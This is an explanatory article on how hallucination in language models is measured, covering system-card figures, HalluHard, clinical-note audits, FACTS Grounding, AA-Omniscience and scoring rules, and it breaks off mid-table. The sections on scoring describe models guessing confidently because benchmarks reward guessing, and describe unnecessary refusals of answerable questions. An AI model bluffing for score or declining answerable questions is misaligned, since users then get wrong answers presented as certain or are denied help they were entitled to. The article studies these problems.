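OpenAI's later error rates can't be compared directly with those from August 2025. According to the news site Aigazine, the older gpt-5-thinking has a claim-level error rate of 1.1% and a response-level rate of 7.3% in the system card for GPT-5.2. In the August card, the rates were 4.5% and 4.8%. The first rate fell by three quarters while the second rose by half, so a general improvement in the model can't explain both changes. OpenAI probably changed the prompts, the grader or the definition of a major error. In the newer test, GPT-5.2 got 0.8%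 of claims wrong, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.1 and 1.1% for gpt-5-thinking. Comparing that 0.8% with the 4.5% in the August card would greatly overestimate the progress.

According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a website that collects companies' claims, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. These are relative changes, so without the underlying rates, a reader can't tell whether the 52.5% reduction was from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to just under 1%.

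OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, uses flagged conversations for its factuality test. It replaces the earlier measures with two others:

- the share of responses with any factual error
- the share of responses that repeat the particular error the user flagged

OpenAI warns that these conversations are especially prone to hallucination, so the rates should be much higher than in ordinary use. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the flagged errors, especially at low reasoning settings.

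Flagged conversations help show whether OpenAI has fixed known problems, but they are less suitable for measuring overall progress. OpenAI picked these prompts because earlier models had failed on them, so a new model with the same overall error rate but different weak points could look better. The set also leaves out errors that users didn't notice, which may be the more harmful ones. Because the section on hallucinations no longer includes a count of correct claims, readers can't tell from it whether the new model says less.

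OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%. This seems to be the test, described elsewhere in the announcement, of misleading claims about the model's own capabilities, such as claiming access to a tool it doesn't have. The 4.2% isn't comparable to the 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking in 2025 because the two numbers measure different things.

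### HalluHard's questions and citations

*HalluHard* (2026) is a benchmark with 950 opening questions about legal cases, academic research, medical guidelines and coding. After each of the first two answers, another language model writes the user's next message, a natural follow-up question, so each conversation has three turns.

In the first three subjects, the prompt tells the model to cite a source for each factual statement. To limit the cost, the researchers used 100 opening questions per subject and checked up to five claims from each response, or at most 1,500 claims per subject. The judge searches the web and can read full documents, including PDFs. It checks two things:

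1. Whether the cited source exists and matches every detail in the citation.
2. Whether the source fully supports what the model wrote about it.

In this test, the judge gives no partial credit. If a model explains a court ruling correctly but dates it to 1955 instead of 1954, the citation fails. A statement with three parts also fails if the source supports only two of them. However, the judge doesn't count a hallucination if the model expresses uncertainty about a source's contents, or if a technical problem prevents the judge from opening the page.

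For coding, the judge instead reads the whole response and looks for invented packages, imports or functions. One such error makes the entire response count as hallucinated. The researchers chose this approach because a function may be defined earlier in the response, and a web search for it alone would wrongly suggest that it doesn't exist.

The models date from August to December 2025, so these results don't show what the best current systems can do. The table gives hallucination rates in percent for three of them, two of which the researchers also tested with web search.

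| Subject | GPT-5-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking, web search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 46.9 | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 87.3 | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 83.8 | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Coding | 41.2 | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 64.8 | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

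Larger and newer models generally did better, and GPT-5-nano, the smallest in its family, had the highest average hallucination rate, at 85.1%. Rates in the three subjects with citations rose over the course of a conversation. The researchers think that models build on their own earlier mistakes. Among seven models, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer to a research question reappeared later, so the rise could also have other explanations, such as follow-up questions that ask for more obscure details. In coding, the rate fell with each turn, apparently because the requests became narrower.

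*HalluHard* does not measure completeness. It argues that checking a fixed number of claims per response reduces the advantage of models that say little. This limit does stop long responses from dominating the average, but a model that makes five safe claims in each response would still get an excellent score.

A model can give users more supported information with little change in its hallucination rate. When the researchers raised Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning effort from low to high on legal questions, its hallucination rate fell only from 46.2% to 44.8%. But the number of different sources it cited rose from 734 to 1,073, and the number of checked claims that passed rose from about 640 to 800. The model also gave more unsupported information.

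### Why the rates differ so much

The choice of prompts alone can change a model's hallucination rate severalfold. Without browsing, o3 made errors in 5.9% of its claims about LongFact's concepts and 24.2% of its claims in biographies. In *HalluHard*'s coding tasks, GPT-5 without reasoning hallucinated in 29% of responses that used Python and 63% of those that used Scala, a less common language.

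Obscure subjects seem to be harder for models than nonexistent ones. *HalluHard* tested models with short questions about little-known artworks and papers and about made-up ones. Models were more likely to decline the questions about made-up items and to guess about the obscure ones. The paper suggests that a model's training data usually contains a few traces of an obscure work, enough to encourage a guess but not enough to get it right. The same model would therefore look more reliable on a benchmark of made-up items than on one of obscure real items.

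*HALoGEN*, published in January 2025, shows this variation across nine tasks, including programming, summarization and finding references for scientific claims. It has 10,923 prompts and an automatic checker for each task. In responses from 14 models, all now old, up to 86% of the claims were hallucinated, depending on the task. A single average over these tasks would mostly reflect how many prompts of each kind the benchmark included.

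Whether a refusal is correct also depends on the task. *HALoGEN* includes some tasks where the model should answer and others where it should decline because the prompt rests on a false premise, such as a meeting between two historical figures who never met. *HALoGEN* therefore reports a utility score that accounts for both errors and refusals, in addition to the share of prompts answered and the hallucination rate for those prompts.

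Web access helps most where the model's own knowledge is weak. Browsing cut o3's error rate by 18.5 percentage points for biographies but by only 1.4 points for LongFact's concepts. In *HalluHard*, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on research questions from 84.0% to 29.6%. But with web search, GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse on legal questions and Claude Opus 4.5 on coding, though both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

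Finding a source is also easier than reading it correctly. For research questions, *HalluHard* reports failed citations and unsupported content separately:

| Model | Citation fails | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

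With web search, both models rarely invented a source or described one incorrectly. GPT-5.2-thinking still made many claims that its sources didn't support, partly because the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. GPT-5.2-thinking cited more research papers and Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, which the researchers think likely explains Claude's lower rate of unsupported claims. Claude's sources were easier to read, but a specialist might have preferred the research papers.

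The table also shows how much the rate depends on what counts as a hallucination. If only bad citations count, GPT-5.2-thinking with web search has a rate of 6.4%, close to OpenAI's figures for everyday prompts. Counting unsupported content as well raises it to 52.6%. OpenAI's grader instead checks whether a claim is true, so it could pass a true claim attached to the wrong paper, which *HalluHard* counts as an error.

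The choice of unit also affects the rate, though less here than the prompts or the definition of an error. For o3 on everyday prompts, OpenAI could report 12.7% of claims or 22.0% of responses, and the second figure would be higher if it included minor errors. *HalluHard* averages claim-level rates for three subjects with a response-level rate for the fourth, coding. Claude Opus 4.5's average of 30.2% with web search is therefore neither the share of its claims nor the share of its responses that contained a hallucination.

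## Inventions and omissions in clinical notes

When a language model writes a doctor's note from the transcript of a consultation, reviewers can compare the note with the transcript to find both hallucinations and omissions. Omissions are harder to identify in answers to most questions, because there is no complete list of what belongs in the answer.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, measured both inventions and omissions in 450 clinical notes. They worked for Tortus AI, a company whose product writes such notes. They used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so their error rates don't describe current models.

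### How doctors labeled the sentences

The team ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each and changed the prompt or the workflow between them. Most of the consultations came from PriMock57, a public collection in which real clinicians talk to actors playing patients. Fifty doctors did the labeling after a short course and a test on the procedure, and two of them reviewed each note. They worked in both directions:

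1. They checked whether the transcript supported each sentence of the note. If it didn't, they labeled the sentence a hallucination.
2. They checked whether each clinically relevant sentence of the transcript appeared in the note. If it didn't, they labeled it an omission.

If the two doctors disagreed, a senior clinician with over 20 years of experience decided. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected, and minor otherwise. For example, leaving out a penicillin allergy could be a major error, while leaving out that the pain began on a Tuesday would probably be a minor one. These grades are judgments about possible harm, since no real patients were involved.

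### Two rates with different denominators

The last three rows of the table are calculated from the study's counts.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences labeled as errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Of these, major | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
| Errors per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |
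| Major errors as a share of sentences checked | 0.65% | 0.58% |

The omission rate was 2.3 times the hallucination rate, but the average note had nine times as many omissions as hallucinations. The rates understate the difference because omissions were measured per transcript sentence and hallucinations per note sentence, and the transcripts had almost four times as many sentences as the notes. Major hallucinations had a higher rate than major omissions, even though there were 3.4 times as many major omissions.

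Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm. This is true per error, but hallucinations may not do more harm overall, because omissions were much more numerous.

The 3.5% omission rate is a share of all transcript sentences, including greetings, small talk and others that don't belong in a note, so the notes missed a larger share of the relevant sentences. If only a quarter of the sentences were clinically relevant, the notes would have missed about 14% of those. Some of the minor omissions may be sensible brevity. Asgari and colleagues point out that a summary has to leave things out, and that the best omission rate depends on the context and the reader.

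The length of the note changes the denominator of the hallucination rate, so one invented sentence gives a rate of 5% in a 20-sentence note and 2.5% in a 40-sentence note. The denominator of the omission rate stays the same for a given consultation, however the model writes the note. Error counts are therefore safer than the two percentages for comparing prompts on the same consultations.

### Did hallucinations and omissions fall together?

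The table shows the number of errors in 25 notes before and after three of the changes.

| Change | Hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New template and writing rules | 4 to 1 (major only) | 24 to 10 | 114 to 74 |
| Listing the facts before writing the note | 9 to 54 | 24 to 47 | 114 to 188 |
| Writing rules for notes in a fixed data format | 4 to 3 | 61 to 0 | 130 to 54 |

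In the first experiment, major hallucinations and major omissions both fell. The new prompt told the model to include important negative findings, such as the absence of a fever, and to write "unknown" when the transcript didn't give a problem's status, so that it could fill in a template without making anything up. In the second experiment, errors of both kinds rose so much that the team dropped the idea. In the third, the major omissions disappeared and hallucinations fell from four to three, but the drop in hallucinations could easily be chance.

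The improved prompt from the first row produced fewer omissions than the team's original prompt but slightly more hallucinations, though most of the added hallucinations were minor. Notes written by clinicians also had slightly more hallucinations and fewer omissions than the model's notes.

These results don't show a fixed trade-off between hallucinations and omissions. The two can rise and fall together, partly because a single mistake may count as both. If a patient reports an allergy and the note denies it, the note contains a false statement and omits the allergy. About 30% of the hallucinations were negations like this. They appeared mostly in the treatment plan, and Asgari and colleagues consider them the most worrying.

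Asgari and colleagues improved their prompts on the same consultations they used to score them, so their best results would probably be somewhat worse on new ones. Their best notes in the fixed format had an average of about 0.1 hallucinations and 2.2 omissions. The team compares this favorably with an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions in notes written by people. But the earlier study used different reviewers, and in the team's own comparison, clinicians omitted less than the model did.

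### How strict the reviewer is

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tested three commercial products that listen to consultations and write the notes. Of 565 notes, 31.3% contained at least one error that passed their checks. This is a share of notes, whereas GPT-4's rate of 1.47% in the earlier study is a share of sentences. Notes in that study averaged 29 sentences, so if hallucinations were independent, about 35% of the notes would have contained at least one.

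The rate also depends heavily on the reviewer's instructions. Fox and colleagues had an AI model propose possible errors. The same model and one from another company then tried to refute them, and a third model settled disagreements. The researchers then had 1,295 of the proposed errors reviewed again with different instructions. A model told to reject any error it could defensibly reject confirmed 9.3% of them. The same model confirmed 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, which raised the share of notes with an error from 27.8% to 96.5%.

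Strict review rejects a larger share of proposed omissions than of proposed fabrications, because the reviewer has to judge what the note should have contained. Fox and colleagues' main review confirmed 24.6% of the proposed fabrications but only 6.1% of the proposed omissions. Omissions made up 23.1% of all confirmed errors, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier human audits. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the reviewers rejected ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A doctor who looks for an allergy in the medication list could still miss it if the note mentions it only in the patient's history.

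AI judges are also much worse at noticing omissions, which leave no text for them to check, than at noticing additions. In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the same researchers gave judge models pairs of notes that differed by one error. Depending on their design, the judges scored the flawed note lower with a probability of 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission, where 0.5 is chance.

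The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged 36.9% of the notes that had an omission and 6.2% of the complete notes. However, listing facts had made GPT-4 worse at writing notes.

Comparing the model's note with a clinician's would save a reviewer some of this work, but clinicians' notes can also contain mistakes. The companion paper found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in each of the 53 clinician-written PriMock57 notes it examined. Asgari and colleagues compared the model's notes with the transcript instead, which avoids treating such mistakes as correct.

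### A pass/fail test of completeness

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark guards against incomplete responses in a simpler way. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,719 prompts, each containing a document and a request, such as a question or a call for a summary. Three judge models first decide whether the response adequately addresses the request, and a response that all three reject counts as inaccurate. The judges also check whether the document supports the response, and a single unsupported claim makes the whole response inaccurate.

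In one example, a user asks what a report lists as the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy. The response says that wind energy is renewable and clean but has some challenges. The report supports all of this, but the response is too vague to qualify. Without the first step, which disqualifies vague responses, a model could score highly by writing only such answers.

The rule lowered the models' scores by 1% to 5%. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 85.8% to 82.9% and lost first place to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which fell from 85.6% to 83.6%. These models are from 2024. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) later replaced the judges, so newer scores aren't comparable with these. The highest score in its table is 74.2%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

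A pass/fail test doesn't show how much an adequate response leaves out. Suppose a document contains ten facts that matter for a request. A response with four of them may pass and get the same full score as a response with all ten. A response with all ten facts and one unsupported claim gets zero, as does a vague response that fails the first step. An omission count would be six for the response with four facts, zero for the two with all ten, and up to ten for the vague one. Severity grades would also show whether a missing fact was a drug allergy or a minor detail. For images, Cheng and colleagues do report coverage of essential facts separately.

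The FACTS Grounding benchmark doesn't require its judges to count omissions, and they couldn't do so anyway, because they assess whether a response is adequate without the document. When Jacovi and colleagues included the document, the judges' decisions matched human labels less well on the main measure. Without it, the three judges still appear to have missed 63%, 74% and 81% of the inadequate responses in a test set of 450. A response is disqualified only if all three judges find it inadequate, so the rule would have caught at most 19% of them. Jacovi and colleagues chose this lenient rule to remove only the worst responses and keep the focus on grounding.

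### Errors among accepted claims

The doctors in Asgari and colleagues' study read every sentence, but many audits examine only the claims that an automatic checker has flagged. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) measured how misleading such audits can be. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each claim with passages from European treatment guidelines and flagged any that seemed to contradict them. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the flagged claims.

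The researchers reviewed by hand all 606 flags from the first round of checking, and a physician confirmed the hallucinations. Of the flags, 284 (47%) were real hallucinations, so counting every flag would have roughly doubled the number of detected hallucinations. The checker was wrong in 235 cases, another 50 claims were correct according to a different source, and 37 matched a different version of the guidelines.

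This review couldn't find errors in the claims that the checker had accepted, so the physician also judged 100 of those without seeing the models' verdicts. The sample came from 300 accepted claims that a second AI judge had examined. The physician reviewed all 11 claims that this judge disputed, of which 3 were wrong, and 89 of the other 289, of which 2 were wrong. Weighting the two groups by their size gives:

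Error rate among accepted claims = (11/300) × (3/11) + (289/300) × (2/89) ≈ 3.2%

About 452 of the 14,274 claims the checker accepted may have been wrong, more than the 284 real hallucinations it flagged. This estimate is based on only five errors in the sample, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 95 to 963, so the checker could also have caught more hallucinations than it missed. One physician made all of these judgments, and a second might have made some of them differently.

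Rewriting the flagged claims reduced errors but also removed some correct information. The researchers ran the system several times, so the 606 flags involved 160 distinct claims. The system weakened 36 of the 160 until they passed the checker, which had flagged 17 of those 36 by mistake. Only 1.7% of the final answers contained a real error, but that figure doesn't count the correct details they lost.

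## AA-Omniscience and declining to answer

For short factual questions, researchers can easily measure completeness as the share a model answers correctly, but deciding how to score "I don't know" is harder.

AA-Omniscience is a benchmark of difficult factual questions from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models. The company launched it in November 2025 and released version 1.1 in October 2026. Its hallucination rate is calculated only over the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a model that rarely makes mistakes can have a high rate.

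### The questions and the four grades

The first version of *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or removed ambiguous ones. For example, several cases were possible answers to a question about remoteness of damage in contract law, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

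Models answer from memory, without web search. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, and that declining is better than a wrong answer. Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then gives each response one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place:

| Grade | Example response |
|---|---|
| Correct | 24.8 |
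| Partially correct | 25 |
| Incorrect | 28.0 |
| Not attempted | The model says it is not certain of the value |

Three measures follow from the grades:

Accuracy = correct / all questions

Hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

Net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The paper calls the net score the Omniscience Index. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that declines every question gets 0. At launch, a score of 0 would have ranked fourth out of 36, because only three models scored above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but point out that no model they tested declined nearly that often. The model that attempted the fewest questions attempted 42% of them, and the next lowest attempted 65%.

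Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models, so most models score lower than on the first version even though they haven't gotten worse. The top score on the first version had risen to 33, achieved by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The current leader scores 67 on the harder set.

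Some of the questions are public, so companies could train their models on them. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports little sign of this. Across 86 models, the scores on public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average.

### An accurate model with a high hallucination rate

Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting leads version 1.1, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference between the two numbers is the share of wrong answers, 12%. The remaining 9% of the questions are those it declined or answered only partially, so:

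Hallucination rate ≈ 12 / (12 + 9) ≈ 57%

The 57% rate is calculated from rounded figures, so the exact rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. Overall, the model gives a wrong answer to only about one question in eight, but when it fails to give the correct answer, it gives a wrong one more often than it declines or answers partially.

A model's hallucination rate can therefore rise because it has learned more. Suppose a model learns the answers to 25 of 100 questions that it used to decline, and nothing else changes:

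| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 15 | 25 | 37.5% | 45 |
| After | 85 | 15 | 0 | 100% | 70 |

The number of wrong answers is the same in both rows. The rate rises to 100% because the model no longer declines anything.

Quite different models have the lowest hallucination rates on version 1.1. Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting has a rate of 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has a rate of 8%. Neither is among the top three by net score, where third place is 64. At these hallucination rates, a model that answered more than about two thirds of the questions correctly would score above 64, so the accuracy of both models must be below that.

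Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) notes that larger models tended to answer more questions correctly in the launch results, so the small model's accuracy is probably far lower. If LFM3-1.7B answered 10% of the questions correctly, an 8% hallucination rate would mean that it got about 7% wrong and declined or partially answered the other 83%, for a net score of about 3. Gemini 4 Carbon's low rate is more informative about errors, because it means the model got at most about 4% of all questions wrong, a third of the leader's share.

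The launch results show that the hallucination rate can be a poor guide to how often a model's answers are wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, 26%, and an accuracy of 16%, while GPT-5 had a rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39%. Leaving out partial answers, these figures imply that about 58% of Haiku's answers and 56% of GPT-5's were wrong. Haiku made fewer errors mainly because it answered fewer questions.

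Artificial Analysis also includes the benchmark in its Intelligence Index, an overall ranking of models, where accuracy has a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. With these weights, a model can lose points by answering more questions correctly. Fable 5.2 would get about 7.90 points for accuracy and 2.14 for its hallucination rate, or 10.04 in total. If it correctly answered another 1% of the questions, all of which it had declined before, its points for accuracy would rise to 8.00. But its hallucination rate would rise to 60%, which would reduce those points to 2.00 and the total to 10.00. The net score doesn't have this problem, since one more correct answer always raises it.

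### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Most benchmarks report accuracy alone and give a declined question the same zero as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that this rewards guessing, just as an exam that gives no marks for a blank answer encourages students to bluff. A model that is 10% sure of an answer gains 0.1 points on average by giving it and nothing by declining.

Companies choose models and training methods partly by their benchmark scores, so this kind of grading can favor models that guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Kalai and colleagues suspect that even on WildBench, "I don't know" would get 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with some hallucinations would get 5 or 6.

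The remedy is old: subtract points for wrong answers, as some school exams do. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points, and declining earns 0. If a model has a probability p of being right, then:

Expected score for answering = p − L × (1 − p)

Answering is better than declining when this is above zero:

p − L × (1 − p) > 0

p × (1 + L) > L

p > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. Solving t = L / (1 + L) for L gives the penalty that produces a chosen threshold:

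L = t / (1 − t)

For a threshold of 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 point. For 0.75, it is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 paper prints 2 by mistake). The table shows the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

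AA-Omniscience's net score uses a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, so it rewards a model for answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues consider this better than no penalty but not right for every use. Making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the weight limit of an elevator.

The size of the penalty for wrong answers can change which model scores highest. Suppose that Gemini 4 Carbon answers 50% of the questions correctly. Its 4% hallucination rate would then mean that it answers 2% of all questions wrongly. With a penalty of 1, it would score 50 − 2 = 48 and Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 12 = 67. With a penalty of 3, Gemini 4 Carbon would score 50 − 6 = 44 and Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 36 = 43.

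### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues also want benchmarks to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. AA-Omniscience prompts models to decline when unsure, but "unsure" could mean 40% or 80% confident. If the prompt states the penalty, a single model can do well at every threshold by guessing when errors carry no penalty and declining when the penalty is high.

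To test this, the researchers gave four models the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, with and without a statement of how they would score the answers. With a penalty of 1, the scores on a scale of −100 to 100 were:

| Model | Scoring not stated | Scoring stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 |

All four improved, so some of their wrong answers came from a lack of instructions about how cautious to be. But they were still overconfident. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero even though the prompt stated the rule, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

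A second comparison suggests that an accuracy score can understate what a cautious model knows. When the prompt did not mention scoring, o4-mini was again slightly more accurate than its more cautious successor, GPT-5-mini (20.6% versus 16.0%). When the prompt said that only correct answers counted and asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate (21.8% versus 20.2%).

GPT-5-mini now attempted another 62% of all the questions, but its share of correct answers rose by less than six percentage points. If its other answers stayed the same, it got only about 9% of the extra questions right, so declining them had avoided many errors and lost few correct answers.

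As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, open rubrics are limited because real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model may follow the rule in a benchmark and still guess in an ordinary conversation, where it has to judge for itself how much harm a mistake would do. A test without a stated penalty is closer to normal use.

### What caution costs

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are not inevitable. They describe a simple program that answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It says "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. In a summary of the work, they say language models can also avoid hallucinating, because they can abstain when uncertain.

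Yona and colleagues agree that a model can avoid errors by declining to answer, but doubt that it can do so without losing many correct answers. Their argument depends on the difference between calibration and discrimination. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are correct. Discrimination is the ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. A model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time has perfect calibration and no discrimination. It can't use its confidence to decline the wrong answers and keep the correct ones, because it is equally confident in all of them.

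Researchers usually measure discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, most values for realistic factual questions were between 0.70 and 0.85. They argue that this is too low for a model to remove most of its errors without also withholding many correct answers.

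One proposal is to plot a utility-error curve. A researcher sets a minimum confidence, has the model decline to answer whenever its confidence is lower, and records the share of all questions answered correctly (the utility) and the share answered wrongly (the error). Raising the minimum step by step traces the curve.

Their own curve comes from the simulation in which cutting errors from 25% to 5% also removed 52% of a model's correct answers. They drew confidence levels for the model's 25,000 correct and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, with an AUROC of 0.71. The last row of the table uses their result, and the two rows above it are calculated from their distributions. The last column gives the penalty for a wrong answer that would make each row the best place to stop.

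| Wrong answers, of all questions | Correct answers, of all questions | Correct answers lost | Matching penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 0 |
| 20% | 72% | 4% | 1 |
| 10% | 53% | 29% | 3 |
| 5% | 36% | 52% | about 4.6 |

Cutting wrong answers from 25% to 20% loses only three correct answers per 100 questions, while cutting them from 10% to 5% loses 17. A model like this one, trained to maximize AA-Omniscience's net score, would stop at 20% wrong. The 5% target makes sense only if a wrong answer does as much harm as 4.6 correct answers do good, which may be true for questions about drug doses but not for trivia.

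Better discrimination reduces the loss of correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, reaching 5% would mean losing about 28% of the correct answers, and the loss would fall below 5% only with an AUROC of 0.95 or more. Yona and colleagues know of no method that achieves this on questions that depend heavily on knowledge.

The simulation may be too pessimistic about some models. Kalai and colleagues ran their test of answering twice, and declining if the answers disagreed, on all four models. Their scores without a stated penalty give the following shares of all questions, before and after the change:

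| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% to 61% | 28% to 9% | 14% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 49% to 42% | 44% to 14% | 14% | 68% |
| Grok 4 | 49% to 36% | 47% to 15% | 27% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% to 34% | 30% to 20% | 8% | 33% |

The simulated model would have to give up about 38% of its correct answers to remove 68% of its wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 gave up only 14%. Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well as the simulation predicts. All four models show the trade-off, but its size depends on the model and the method. This method takes three queries per question instead of one.

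A more basic objection is that models may already contain a better signal. Some researchers think that language models internally represent whether a statement is true, and that better tools could detect this. Yona and colleagues support the search for such a signal but doubt that it exists for the whole range of obscure facts. They note that existing detection tools often fail on new kinds of questions, and that models make some errors with high confidence.

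### Answering with a hedge

Yona and colleagues propose that models should say how sure they are instead of either answering without qualification or declining. Suppose a well-calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of a set of answers. If it declines to give any of them, it avoids the 40% that are wrong but withholds the 60% that are right. If it gives them all with a phrase such as "I think", the user gets the correct answers along with a warning that any of them may be wrong.

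The hedges are useful only if they match the model's confidence in each answer. To measure this, the researchers ask the model the same question many times and count how often the new answers agree with the original one. They then estimate how likely a reader would think the answer was, judging only by its wording:

Faithfulness = 1 − average gap between the model's confidence and the confidence its wording conveys

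Suppose a model's repeated answers agree with its original answer 60% of the time. If it writes "definitely 1961", which a reader might take as 95% certain, the gap is 0.35 and the faithfulness is 0.65. "Probably 1961", taken as 65% certain, would score 0.95. On a version of this measure that weights each level of confidence equally, current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, where 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the model's confidence.

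This proposal also changes what counts as a hallucination. Yona and colleagues reserve the word for errors stated with confidence, so a model could lower its hallucination rate by hedging its false statements without making fewer of them. AA-Omniscience would probably still grade a wrong answer that begins with "I think" as incorrect, because its "not attempted" grade applies only when the model gives no answer.

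Hedging may also annoy users who prefer decisive answers. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can mark just the doubtful part of a response, such as one date or one line of code. Hedging doesn't help with errors that the model repeats every time, since its confidence in those is high. They see no remedy for these errors except giving the model more knowledge.

### Hallucination F1

Neither the net score nor the hallucination rate shows whether a model declined a question it could have answered. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, propose a measure that does. It compares a model before and after a change meant to reduce hallucination, and counts a refusal as unnecessary if the original model had answered that question correctly:

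Precision = correct / (correct + wrong)

Recall = correct / (correct + unnecessary refusals)

Hallucination F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The researchers used it to compare three methods on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Knowledge probing trains a model to decline questions it previously got wrong. Self-consistency has the model answer several times and decline if the answers disagree. VeriFY, their own method, trains the model to check its first answer with a related question before deciding whether to respond.

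The table shows results in percent for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. The hallucination rate and net score apply AA-Omniscience's formulas to the paper's counts, and the VeriFY results are for the version with the highest F1.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Unnecessary refusals | Other refusals | Hallucination rate | Net score | Hallucination F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.5 | 40.5 | – | – | 91.0 | 15.0 | – |
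| Knowledge probing | 33.5 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 38.5 | 8.6 | 27.8 | 70.5 |
| Self-consistency | 14.8 | 1.7 | 40.6 | 42.8 | 2.0 | 13.1 | 41.2 |
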